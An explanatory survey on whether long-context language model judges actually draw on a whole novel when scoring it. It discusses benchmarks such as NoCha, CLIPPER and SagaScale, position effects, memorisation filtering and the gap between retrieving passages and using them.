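# Whether long-context language model judges use an entire book

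## What it means for a judge to use a whole book

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, rank or criticise a text. Developers use such judges mostly to grade the output of other models, because human graders are slow and expensive, and the texts are usually short. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared seven earlier collections of test cases for judges and found that the average text length in each was between 94 and 446 tokens, a few paragraphs at most. A novel is hundreds of times longer. People now want judges to score novels as well, and they usually ask for an overall score, meaning one rating for the whole book or for one quality of the whole book, such as its plot. A judge will nearly always return a number, but it is much harder to tell how much of the book that number depends on.

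### How a novel gets into a model

A token is the unit of text that a model processes, about three quarters of an English word by the estimate in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Recent novels average roughly 120,000 to 130,000 tokens. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean of 127,324 over 67 books, and *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) reports a mean of 121,000 over 600. Early models could take in 8,000 tokens, according to Google's *Long context*, or around a fifteenth of a novel that long. Some windows now hold several such novels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill 922,000, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page lists 1 million. The longest novel in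 Yang and Jin's collection, at 397,000 tokens, would fill less than half of either window.

When a model processes a token, an operation called attention lets it draw on earlier tokens, weighting some heavily and others hardly at all. Some models, including Google's Gemma 4, alternate layers that attend only to nearby tokens with layers that attend to the entire input, as the primer *Gemma 4* explains.

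When a book is too long for the model's context window, or too expensive to send in full, the usual alternative is search. A program cuts the book into excerpts, ranks them by how well they match the question, and passes only the best matches to the model. Karpinska and colleagues tried this with excerpts of about 285 words, and even their largest setting, 50 excerpts, covered at most 39% of any book. Search works tolerably for a question about a particular event, which tends to share words with the passage that answers it. It works poorly for scoring, because no particular passage matches the question of whether a plot is good.

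### Why people want whole-book scores, and two ways to get them

Reading time limits how many whole books people can judge. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults read English fiction silently at 260 words a minute. At that rate, a novel of 98,600 words, the average length in Karpinska and colleagues' collection, takes more than six hours just to read. Reading each of Yang and Jin's 600 novels once would take one person around 3,500 hours. They call human annotation on that scale impractical and relied instead on ratings that readers had already left on the review site Goodreads.

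Sending a novel to a model costs very little by comparison. A 130,000-token novel costs $1.30 at GPT-6 Astra's listed price of $10 per million input tokens, and about $1 at the $8 listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. If the scores were any good, recommendation systems and writers who want criticism of a draft could use them.

The obvious procedure is one-pass judging, where the judge gets the whole book in one prompt and gives it a score. In chunk-based judging, the judge works part by part, or from summaries of the parts, and the results are then combined. Yang and Jin tried three versions of chunk-based judging. In the first, the judge scores each chapter alongside a plot summary of the earlier chapters, and the book's score is the average. In the second, the judge revises a running review after every chapter. In the third, the judge scores a plot summary, an analysis of the characters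 and some excerpts that show the style, without seeing the full text.

One-pass judging puts every sentence of the book into the model's input, but that doesn't establish whether the model uses them all. Chunk-based judging gives the model each chapter in a much shorter input, but a detail that links two distant chapters is lost unless a summary includes it. Researchers check summaries for faithfulness, meaning whether the source text supports every statement in the summary. This check doesn't detect omissions, so a summary can pass it and still leave out a fact the judge needs.

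### Four senses of "using the book"

The claim that a judge "uses the whole book" can mean at least four things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

1. Finding: when someone asks about a given passage, the judge can locate it and report its content.
2. Finding at any depth: the judge does this equally well wherever in the book the passage lies.
3. Connecting: the judge can draw a conclusion that needs evidence from widely separated parts of the book. Another name for this is global reasoning.
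4. Scoring on the text: the judge's score depends on the content of those passages, so that a change in the story which ought to matter to a reader moves the score.

In an invented mystery of thirty equal chapters and 130,000 tokens, Ruth Adler watches her father burn the only copy of his will in the kitchen stove in chapter 3. In chapter 20, about 70,000 tokens later, a solicitor reads the will aloud and Ruth inherits the house. Nobody mentions a duplicate or a forgery, then or later, because the author forgot that the will had been burned. In the last chapter, Ruth sells the house and leaves town.

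If a user asks what the solicitor reads aloud in chapter 20 and the judge answers correctly, the judge has shown that it can find a detail. "Needle in a haystack" tests measure this ability by planting a sentence in a long text and asking the model for it. Current models are very good at this, and Google reports about 99% for its own on a single planted item. But a correct answer about chapter 20 doesn't show that the judge can do the same for chapter 14. Performance might change solely because of where the relevant text lies in the input, which is called a position effect. The best-known version is "lost in the middle", where models use the start and end of an input better than its middle. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) tested models on novels and found that the position of a passage affected how well they understood it.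 To test for this with Ruth's novel, one would move the will-reading scene to several depths, or ask equally hard questions about every chapter, and see whether accuracy stays level.

A judge could pass that test and still miss the contradiction. It might correctly report, in answer to separate questions, that the father burned the will and that the solicitor read it out, without ever comparing the two facts. To test whether it connects them, one could give the judge two claims in separate prompts, one saying that Ruth inherits under a will her father had earlier destroyed, and the other that she inherits under a will he had kept safe. The judge earns credit only if it calls the first true and the second false. The share of such pairs in which a model labels both claims correctly is its pair accuracy, and guessing gives 25%. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that has long since been replaced,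 found a planted sentence 100% of the time in 128,000 tokens of text, yet Karpinska and colleagues measured its pair accuracy on claims about novels at 40.2%. Some of those claims didn't need distant evidence, so the figure isn't a pure measure of connecting, but it does show that a perfect needle score does not establish comprehension.

Scoring on the text is a further step. A judge may explain the problem with the will perfectly when asked, yet have given the plot 8 out of 10 a moment earlier without taking the problem into account. An altered-text test can show whether this happened. The tester changes, removes or reorders part of the text and checks whether the score responds as it should. In this case, the tester would add a few sentences to chapter 20 in which the solicitor explains that the father had lodged a duplicate, then compare the plot scores of the two versions.

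This is hard to do well. Yang and Jin found that commercial models gave the same book noticeably different ratings from one run to the next, even at the setting meant to suppress randomness, so a single before-and-after comparison could easily mislead. The comparison also needs a control version with the same amount of added text that explains nothing, because the repaired chapter is slightly longer than the original. Since many readers forgive a plot hole, an unchanged plot score after one small repair is only weak evidence against the judge. An unchanged score after the middle ten chapters were removed would be very strong evidence against it.

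The four senses also don't strictly build on one another. Clumsy dialogue in chapter 20 could lower a score for style even if the judge hadn't connected that chapter with any other part of the book. Conversely, showing that a judge has an ability doesn't show that it used that ability to reach its score.

### Why the window and attention settle nothing

A large enough context window means that the software will accept the book, but not that the judge uses the whole book in any of the four senses. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics problems, questions and coding tasks inside inputs of growing length. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the inputs grew, although the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the inputs stayed well within the advertised windows. The tasks did not involve novels,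 and newer models may well lose less. Still, the result shows that a model can do a task worse with a long text than with the relevant part alone, even when the text fits in the window and the model can find that part.

Attention does not guarantee use either. A layer that attends to the entire input gives some weight to every token, including those in chapter 20, but that weight can be so small that deleting the chapter would not change the score. A large weight would not prove much more, because the model might be drawing on the solicitor's name or the tone of the scene rather than on the fact that the will should be ash.

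### What the opening and the ending give away

A judge that read only the first three and last three chapters of Ruth's novel would get a surprising amount right. It could identify the genre, setting, point of view and main characters. It could assess the prose sentence by sentence, and its assessment would probably hold for the rest of the book, since most writers' skill doesn't change much between chapter 3 and chapter 15. It could tell what mystery opens the book, whether the ending resolves it, and how Ruth has changed. It would even have read about the burned will. From this it could write a fluent, specific review and give a sensible score.

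It could not determine whether the middle drags, whether a subplot disappears, or whether chapters 11 and 16 are effectively the same scene. It also could not resolve the question of the will. It would see the father destroy the will and Ruth sell the house at the end, but it would not see chapter 20, which might explain how both could happen.

A plausible score is not evidence that a judge read the whole book, and neither is agreement with readers' ratings alone. If good openings tend to belong to good books, a judge that reads only openings will agree with readers some of the time. Yang and Jin count something like this as an advantage of summary-based judging, because writers could get useful scores from a plot outline, character designs and writing samples before finishing the book.

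### Two rival answers, and one in between

One answer is that the score reflects a reading of the whole book. There is a decent case for this, since the full text is in the input, some layers of the model can draw on all of it, and current models find single passages in very long inputs almost without error. Whatever the judge extracts from the middle is at least available when it produces the score. On this view, the remaining errors are in taste or reasoning, like those a human reviewer makes after finishing the book.

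The rival answer is that the judge bases its score on the book's beginning and end and on surface cues, which are features such as length, style or a blurb that can move a score without the judge understanding the book. A rating on a ten-point scale carries very little information, and a judge can produce a reasonable one from very little text, so the task doesn't require a complete reading. Chen and colleagues describe a smaller-scale case in which a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The reply ran to about 12,000 tokens of well-organised background but spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem, which was the point of the question. The model Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while human graders gave it 5.87. One case proves little about novels, but a book contains far more surface material that could impress a judge than a technical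 report does.

An intermediate possibility is that a judge can find, and even connect, whatever someone asks it about, yet not use it when scoring. This is easy to overlook because such a judge could still do very well on tests. A question about the will directs the judge to it, but when asked to rate the plot from 1 to 10, the judge would have to raise the issue unprompted, along with every other possible inconsistency. Thirty chapters make 435 pairs of chapters to compare. Google warns that accuracy drops when a prompt asks for several pieces of information at once, and that a user who wants 100 of them at 99% accuracy would likely need to send 100 requests. Giving an overall score requires far more information than that in a single request.

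Studies of mathematics marking show that judges can be too generous even when the texts are so short that length is unlikely to be the cause. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models mark 224 real exam answers from high-school students, with instructions to separate correct from incorrect reasoning before giving a score. Gemini 3 Pro and the human expert differed by two points or more on 64 answers. The largest group of these disagreements, 26, concerned how severely to penalise an error, and the judge often gave partial credit where the human applied the marking scheme strictly. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) found that one judge of university-level proofs, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of them, while human experts passed 67.7%. Such leniency is as consistent with missing an error as with seeing it and discounting it. It would be harder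 to demonstrate in a novel, because a marking scheme sets the penalty for a mathematical error, but no such scheme exists for an error about, say, a burned will.

If the judge doesn't really understand the middle of the book, a better scoring prompt will not fix that. If it does understand the middle but doesn't use that understanding when it scores, having it first list the main events and check them against one another might recover much of what is missing. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* proposes this kind of remedy for long inputs: the model recites the relevant evidence before it attempts the problem.

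## Checking single claims against a whole novel

It makes sense to ask how much of a novel a judge understands before asking whether it uses that understanding when it scores. One direct way to test this is to give a model the full text and a one-sentence claim about the story, and ask whether the claim is true. The answer is easy to mark, and the claim can be about anything from one line of dialogue to a fact that requires the whole plot to establish.

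### How NoCha works

NoCha, short for "a novel challenge", is the 2024 test on which GPT-4 Turbo had a pair accuracy of 40.2%. Newer models have replaced all the ones it covered, so its scores are out of date. Its design and error analysis still matter, partly because later tests borrow from them.

Karpinska and colleagues recruited 23 keen readers, 18 of them paid freelancers, and let them pick books they had already read. Of the 67 titles, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024, which limited what a model could know about them from its training. The other four are classics, such as *Little Women*. For each book, a reader wrote about 15 pairs of claims, for a total of 1,001 pairs. Each pair had a true claim and a false claim about the same event, which differed only in the false information. A model had drafted one of the two claims in about 30% of the pairs. The readers also wrote explanations of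 why each false claim was false. They produced six to ten pairs an hour, and found that good ones became much harder to write after the first 10 or 15 per book.

One true claim about Kristen Perrin's mystery *How to Solve Your Own Murder* is that Emily Sparrow was pregnant with John's child and disappeared in 1966. The chapters set in 1966 leave open which of two men is the father. Late in the book, in the present day, John tells a woman named Annie that he is her grandfather. Annie's mother was Emily's baby, so John was the baby's father. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled the claim false on the grounds that the text never states outright who the father was.

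To check that people could do the task, the researchers hired second readers for six of the books. These readers agreed with the original labels on 148 of 152 claims, or 97.4%. One disagreement was over whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three, a detail the book mentions once. Models get credit only for pairs, so the fairer figure to compare with their accuracy is the readers' agreement on pairs, which the paper's appendix gives as 72 of 76, or 94.7%.

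### What the pairs reveal

A model that answers "true" every time gets half of all single claims right, but no pairs. A model that strongly favors one answer can also score below the 25% expected from guessing. LongLLaMA, a small downloadable model, accepted 63.8% of the true claims but rejected only 19.7% of the false ones, and it got both claims right in 4.9% of pairs. All five downloadable models in the test scored below 25% on pairs.

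The six commercial models did better. The fourth column of the table is the product of the second and third, the share of pairs a model would get right if its errors on the two claims were independent.

| Model (2024) | True claims right | False claims right | Pairs expected if errors were independent | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 49.4% |
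| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7% | 83.7% | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 46.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 78.8% | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.7% | 78.1% | 40.4% | 34.2% |

The ranking is approximate because some books were too long for some models and the Gemini models refused to process many others. On the 354 pairs that all six models completed, GPT-4o got 58.2% right.

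GPT-4o labeled both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs, slightly below the 58.8% expected if its errors on the two claims were independent. A score above 58.8% would be less surprising, because some events are harder to follow than others, and a model that had lost track of an event would probably get both claims about it wrong. Its errors would then be concentrated in fewer pairs. The published counts show the opposite. Of 617 pairs, GPT-4o got 344 fully right and only 15 fully wrong. In the remaining 258 it gave both claims the same label, calling both true in 134 pairs and both false in 124. The other five models followed the same pattern, with both labels wrong in only 2% to 5% of pairs.

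A model that had an event backwards would have labeled the true claim false and the false claim true. These models mostly failed to tell the two versions apart. Some of these failures were pedantic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, rejected a true claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* because the text never explicitly calls a certain ghost benevolent, although the ghost cheers the heroine up and tries to protect her. But if a judge accepts both versions of an event, its score can hardly depend on which one is in the book.

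A model can also label a claim correctly but give a wrong explanation. Three of the researchers, who knew seven of the books well, read the models' explanations for those books. When the label was correct, GPT-4o's explanation was wrong in 15 of 69 cases, Gemini 1.5 Flash's in 27 of 41, and Claude 3 Opus's, the best of the group, in 13 of 77. In one case GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about Laura McHugh's thriller *Safe and Sound*, but supported its answer by quoting a sentence about a choking that appears nowhere in the book. Claude 3 Opus included quotations in about half of its answers, and those that the researchers checked were real, but answers with quotations were no more likely to be correct. People who read a judge's review of a novel should probably not take well-chosen quotations as proof that its verdict is sound.

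### Where the evidence lies, and what surrounds it

Readers of eight of the books went back over 121 pairs and marked how much text each one needed. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of the pairs, and a passage of up to a few paragraphs was enough for 39.7%. The remaining 47.9% needed global reasoning, which draws on evidence scattered through the book. The six commercial models had a pooled accuracy of 59.8% on the sentence-level pairs, 47.6% on the passage-level pairs and 41.6% on the global ones.

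The order is what one would expect, but the sentence-level group contains only 15 pairs, and not every model follows the order. GPT-4 Turbo did about as well on global pairs (45.5%) as on sentence-level ones (46.2%), and worst on passages. The 59.8% accuracy on sentence-level pairs is more telling than the order. Despite GPT-4 Turbo's perfect needle score, it and its contemporaries between them missed two in five of the pairs that a sentence or two of the novel would have settled. A planted sentence is easier to find because it has nothing to do with the text around it, whereas a novel's own sentences are surrounded by thousands of others about the same people and places.

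Accuracy also varied by genre, at 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction, where the author invents some of the world's rules. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models rely on general knowledge when a story takes place in the real world. Speculative novels were also the longest, so length may explain some of the difference, but models did better on historical novels than on contemporary ones even though the historical novels were longer. If the suggestion is right, part of each score reflects plausible guessing about how people behave rather than reading.

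These results don't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. Across the novels, length had no clear relation to the commercial models' accuracy, but claims about long novels differ from claims about short ones. Four story collections allowed a cleaner comparison. The researchers took claims about individual pieces and gave each model either the relevant piece alone (8,500 tokens on average) or the whole collection (81,000 to 129,000 tokens), so that only the amount of irrelevant text changed.

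Claude 3 Opus got 44 of 69 pairs right with the piece alone and 26 of 69 with the whole collection. On the 25 pairs that every model completed both ways, GPT-4o fell from 72% to 48% and Claude 3 Opus from 72% to 32%. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 48%, and the other three lost 8 or 12 points, or only two or three pairs. Irrelevant text therefore substantially lowered the accuracy of at least some 2024 models. But even with a text the length of a short story, no model got more than 72% of those 25 pairs right, so a good part of what NoCha measures is difficulty with reading fiction closely at any length.

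### How much of a book a claim needs

In Karpinska and colleagues' search test, GPT-4o saw only the excerpts that a program ranked highest for words shared with the claim. With five excerpts, or roughly 1.5% of an average book, it got 28.2% of pairs right, barely better than guessing. It got 44.1% right with 25 excerpts and 49.7% with 50, which made up 17% of a book on average. GPT-4o received those 50 excerpts in order of rank rather than in the order they appear in the book.

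Only GPT-4o with the full text did better than GPT-4o with excerpts, which made up about a sixth of each novel. Every other model did worse even with the entire novel, although Claude 3 Opus came within a fraction of a point. On the 353 or 354 pairs that allow a direct comparison, GPT-4o scored 51.0% with excerpts and 58.2% with the book, so the rest of the text added about seven points. A pair accuracy of around 50% is no evidence that a model uses a whole novel, since a model can reach it without having most of the text.

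Most of a novel may still matter, because the program chose a different sixth of the book for each claim, and the excerpts for all 15 claims could together cover much more of it. GPT-4o also kept improving with more text on claims that needed scattered evidence. Its accuracy on them rose from 25.9% with five excerpts to 29.3% with 25 and 41.4% with 50, with no sign of levelling off. The baseline does show that checking any one claim takes little of the book at a time, provided that something points to the right part, as the claim's wording does here. A request for an overall score gives no such guidance.

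### Training models on synthetic claims

By early 2025 the best score on NoCha had risen to 67.4%. Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) report that figure in *CLIPPER* for OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. They wanted to know whether training could teach much smaller models the same skill, so they needed to produce thousands of claims without paying people to read the books.

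The researchers first gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a whole book and asked it for pairs of true and false claims, with reasoning that cited the relevant chapters. When they checked 52 of these claims by hand, 26.9% were free of errors and 28.9% cited the wrong chapters. They then tried compressing each book first. One model outlined the book chapter by chapter, which reduced an average of 90,000 tokens to about 8,700, and another model wrote a summary of a few paragraphs. When Claude worked from the outline and summary, 83.3% of its claims were free of errors and 4.6% cited the wrong chapters.

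A leading model of the time did more reliable work from an outline than from the novel, which slightly supports chunk-based judging. But the comparison includes only 52 claims from one method and 66 from the other, all about six famous books. It also somewhat favours outlines, because they come with chapter numbers.

Pham and colleagues used the outlines of 479 public-domain books to make about 19,000 claims, and trained three small models on 16,000 of them. On held-out books, pair accuracy rose from 27.9% to 76.0% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and from 51.0% to 73.9% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. The gains on NoCha were far smaller, from 16.5% to 32.2% for Llama and from 24.1% to 32.4% for Qwen. The researchers think this is because their own claims concern events that appear in a chapter outline, while human readers often ask about small details that an outline leaves out. A model that judges a novel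 from summaries could therefore miss many of the details that readers thought worth a claim.

One model did better on claims that spanned several chapters when it was trained only on claims about single chapters (78.2%) than when it was trained only on multi-chapter claims (74.8%). The researchers suspect that models of this size can't learn much from the harder, multi-chapter examples.

The trained models also kept the weakness seen in NoCha's counts. On claims about several chapters, the trained Qwen model wrongly rejected 37 true claims and wrongly accepted 97 false ones. In 95 cases it accepted both the true claim and its false twin. In one such pair, a crew explores a planet either from a jet boat without landing or by landing their spaceship. The most common changes the model missed were altered events and swapped characters.

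The researchers also checked whether accuracy depended on where the events came in the book. For claims about a single chapter, one of the trained models scored about 82% when the events came in the first two-fifths of the book and about 78% when they came in the last fifth. The researchers saw no strong sign that accuracy dropped in the middle. For claims that joined two or more chapters, accuracy was highest when the chapters lay 40,000 to 60,000 tokens apart, and about 10 points lower when they were closer together or further apart. If distance made these claims harder, the closest chapters should have been the easiest, so the pattern looks more like noise or uneven difficulty than an effect of distance. These results come from a single small model that had just been trained on this exact task, with books of under 128,000 tokens. They show that a model can learn to check claims about evenly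 across a book, but not that a general-purpose judge does.

### From half the answers to four-fifths

The strongest published result on questions about whole novels comes from *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They collected 1,124 questions about 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens and the Chinese novels more than 320,000. For each novel, they took the plot and character summaries from its online encyclopedia page, matched these with passages from the book, and had a model write questions with short, checkable answers. A second model verified the answers on the web. They also dropped questions whose keywords brought up few Google results, because they thought real readers would be unlikely to ask them. When they checked 100 of the remaining questions by hand, 95 were fully correct, so even a perfect reader would probably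 lose a few points.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from mid-2025, answered 79.6% correctly with the full text in its prompt. The next best were Gemini 2.5 Flash at 72.5% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 72.1%, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 49.6%. All four models have context windows of a million tokens, large enough to hold each book in full.

Du and colleagues ran two search methods for comparison. In the simple one, the model received the three excerpts that best matched the question, a total of 1,536 tokens, which is less than 1% of the median book. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 50.1% of the questions this way. The instructions for writing the questions required each one to draw on several passages, or on different parts of the same passage, but evidently half of them need very little text. In the second method, the model wrote its own search queries and could refine them over up to eight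 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.6% with this method, and Claude Opus 4 scored highest, with 64.8%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro thus scored 19 points higher with the full text than with repeated searches, and nearly 30 points higher than with a single search. On NoCha, GPT-4o had gained only about seven points from the full text. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because the NoCha search supplied more than ten times as much text and the questions were of a different type. Still, Gemini's result is good evidence that by 2025 the best model benefited substantially from having the whole novel.

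Some models also lost points because they didn't put their answers in the requested format. With a whole novel in the prompt, OpenAI's o1 failed to do so 31.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 26% of the time, so their scores understate how well they understood the text. The formatting instruction came before the novel in the prompt. A judge that receives its scoring instructions before 130,000 tokens of fiction could make the same mistake.

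### Books the model already knows

A model may be able to answer a question about *Frankenstein* without being given the text, because its training data contains the novel, along with summaries, study guides and reviews. Unless a test rules this out, a high score on a well-known book could reflect what the model memorized in training rather than its use of the supplied text.

To remove questions that models could answer from memory, Du and colleagues put every question to four leading models without the book and deleted any that at least one model got right. They started with 11,584 questions and threw out 10,460, most of them because of this filter. Models could therefore answer thousands of fairly detailed questions about these novels from memory.

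On the questions that survived, no model scored above 11.7% without the book. The models used in the filter were bound to score low, because their correct answers were grounds for deleting a question, but even they didn't score zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of those models, got 10.4% when the researchers asked again, so a single attempt evidently doesn't reveal everything a model remembers. Karpinska and colleagues raise a deeper problem with such tests. A model might fail to recall a fact unaided and yet benefit from half-remembering the book once it has the text. Such recognition could account for some of the 79.6%, but it is unlikely to account for most of the gap between that score and 10.4%.

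When Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from classic novels in which an earlier test had replaced the characters' names, it recognised the originals and pointed out the substitutions. NoCha mainly uses recent books because models are less likely to have memorised them. Its few classics give mixed evidence on how much memory helps. GPT-4o got 11 of 15 pairs right on *The Great Gatsby*, well above its average, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 11 of 48 on the three classics that fitted its context window, well below its average. Models did about equally well on books from 2023 and 2024, although the 2023 books were more likely to be in the training data. Outside knowledge also misled one of the NoCha readers, who wrote a faulty claim about *Gatsby* after confusing the book with the film.

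Prior knowledge of a book probably confounds scoring more than it confounds question answering. A model that knows critics admire a novel can give it a plausible score without remembering a single scene. It can't rely on reputation when scoring an unpublished manuscript, so a judge that looks good on famous books may be less useful to the writer of a new one.

### Whether accuracy holds as books get longer

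In Du and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy held steady from the shortest books to those approaching a million tokens, while the accuracy of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined. On average, full-text accuracy was 6.3 points lower over the whole collection than over the books under 128,000 tokens. Long inputs don't explain all of that decline, because the simple search method's accuracy fell by 6.8 points in the same comparison, even though the model never received more than 1,536 tokens. Longer books must be harder to search, have harder questions, or both.

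*Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It tested whether seven leading models could report a novel's plot, the layout of its world, and how much time passes in the story. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, about half of a typical novel.

The two findings can both be right. The answer to a short-answer question can usually be found in one or a few places in the book. To work out how much time passes in a novel, a reader has to add up hints from every chapter, and missing a few makes the total wrong. If this explains the difference, the more pessimistic result is more relevant to judging, because assessing pace or structure also requires combining evidence from the whole text.

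Another test, Fiction.LiveBench, uses stories from Fiction.live, a site where people write and discuss serial fiction. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, its questions require a model to follow the order of events, infer what the text only implies and keep track of what each character knows. Each story comes in several lengths, from the original down to nearly the shortest version that preserves the key details, and models answer the same questions at every length. The NoCha story collections follow the same logic, but Fiction.LiveBench improves on them because the extra text belongs to the same story. Its weakness is that it has only 36 questions. Each is worth nearly three points, and a model whose true accuracy was 90% could easily score anywhere from 80% to 100% on a given set, so a small dip at one length means little.

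The models that Du and colleagues tested all date from mid-2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are more than a year newer, and models have improved quickly at this task. The best NoCha score rose by nearly 12 points between mid-2024 and early 2025. Current models would therefore probably score at least 79.6% on questions like these.

### Are the claims unfairly hard?

One objection to NoCha is that its readers set out to trip the models up. They were instructed to write claims that would be "tricky" for a model, and to make the false claims long, hard to verify and partly true. A model could follow a story well enough for ordinary purposes and still fail half of the pairs.

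A pair accuracy of 55.8% doesn't mean that GPT-4o missed 44% of the book. Many claims contain several details, and misjudging one is enough to get the whole claim wrong. If a model were right about each detail 90% of the time, it would correctly judge a true claim with three details only 73% of the time.

The objection is weaker against the comparison with people. The claims were tricky for models, but second readers got nearly all of them right, so ordinary reading can overcome the difficulty. The objection doesn't apply to comparisons that use the same claims in both conditions, because the claims are equally tricky each time. Claude 3 Opus got 44 pairs right when given only the relevant story, and 18 fewer when the rest of the collection surrounded it.

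SagaScale selected its questions in the opposite way. They come from encyclopedia summaries, and the popularity filter favoured characters and events that people look up. It kept a question about why the defence in Wilkie Collins's *The Law and the Lady* couldn't prove that Sara Macallan had meant to obtain arsenic. Among those it removed was one about which direction travellers must take on the easier route between two places in a fantasy novel. The 79.6% is therefore a score on prominent facts, and part of the gap between it and the NoCha results must come from easier questions rather than better models.

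Both tests also cover little of each book. In NoCha, fifteen claims of 18 words each deal with only a small part of a 98,600-word novel. A model could get all fifteen right even if it used nothing from several chapters that none of the claims concern. Karpinska and colleagues did not record where in each novel the evidence lay, because a reader can't rule out that a hint elsewhere helped.

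## Connecting distant parts of a story

On NoCha, models from 2024 were least accurate on claims whose evidence was scattered through the book. Such claims can be hard because a model has to collect several facts, or because it also has to work out what those facts imply together. Judging whether a plot makes sense depends mostly on working out implications.

### Collecting facts and combining them

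Integration means combining two or more passages to draw a conclusion not found in any one of them. In Ruth's novel, the will is burned in one chapter and read in another. Neither event is a mistake on its own, but together they are inconsistent, and changing either chapter could fix the problem.

Repeated retrieval is easier. If a user asks who burned the will and who read it aloud, the model can look up the two answers separately and combine them. Lookups can also form a chain. To say where the person who read the will lives, a model must first find out who that person is and then search for their address. *MuSiQue* (2021) is a collection of multi-step questions in which each step needs the answer to the one before. A chain makes the search harder, but each step still ends at a passage that states what the model needs.

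*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) describes a way to check whether a model needs to use facts together. The tester runs the model with one necessary fact removed from the text, then again with only the other removed. If a trivial combination of the two outputs gives the right answer, the model may never have used one fact to interpret the other. A model could easily answer the question about who burned the will and who read it this way, but not a question about whether Ruth's inheritance makes sense, because there is no contradiction when either chapter is missing.

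A task can also require the whole text without requiring any integration. *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes how much information a task needs from how hard that information is to find. Counting the syllables in a document requires every word, but one can count them a word at a time. Working out whether New York's mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy requires only two facts, but they are in different parts of an article. Assessing a novel's coherence requires a lot of information that is hard to find, and Goldman and colleagues found few tests that demand both.

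### Finding the right chapters

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Reading Between the Chapters*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write 1,853 questions about 14 public-domain books. The questions can be used to compare how much of the evidence a system finds with how well it answers. Each question requires evidence from two to six chapters, and the median distance between the first and last of these is half the book. One question asks which cough recurs in *Black Beauty* and what it comes to mean. The narrator hears a mare named Ginger cough during a stable fire, again after hard hunting rides, and years later at a London cab stand, when she is a ruined horse. An early version of the researchers' search system found passages about another character's cough and answered about him instead.

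The system was redesigned four times, and every version was tested on the same 80 questions about *Black Beauty*. An LLM judge marked an answer wrong if its main point contradicted the reference answer or was about different events or characters.

| Version | Required chapters found | Answers flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 35% |
| 2 | 52% | 22% |
| 3 | 69% | 40% |
| 4 | 72% | 30% |
| 4b | 71% | 21% |

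Version 3 found many more of the required chapters than version 2 but gave nearly twice as many wrong answers, partly because its new checking step often rejected correct passages for not using the question's words. Versions 4 and 4b are easier to compare because they found almost the same share of the chapters. Version 4b also gave the answering model summaries and notes on the whole book, along with some new rules for reading the passages, and it made seven fewer errors. That is a small difference on a single novel, but it is what one would expect if a model needs some grasp of the whole story to interpret a passage correctly.

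Stronger models did well when they were told where to look. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.7 Sol each wrote a reference answer to every question after being told which chapters the question required. GPT-6 Astra graded the answers without being told which model had written them, and both models averaged 91.4 out of 100 on a scale that reserves 20 points for explaining how the chapters relate. The grader was also a model, and the books are classics that were probably in all three models' training data. Even so, current models seem able to connect passages half a novel apart once someone has pointed them out.

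### Remembering order without following the plot

Coherence depends partly on the order of events, but a model can recall that order without following the story. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the full text of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, then showed them two 50-word passages from it and asked which came first. They also tested 97 Goodreads members who had finished the novel within the previous 30 days.

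Readers and models both performed close to chance when the passages were near each other and improved as the distance grew. Both models reached at least 70% accuracy for passages far apart. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from the readers' at any distance, while the larger model did better than the readers when the passages were 16,000 to 24,000 words apart. However, the models had an advantage because the novel was in their input, while the readers relied on memory.

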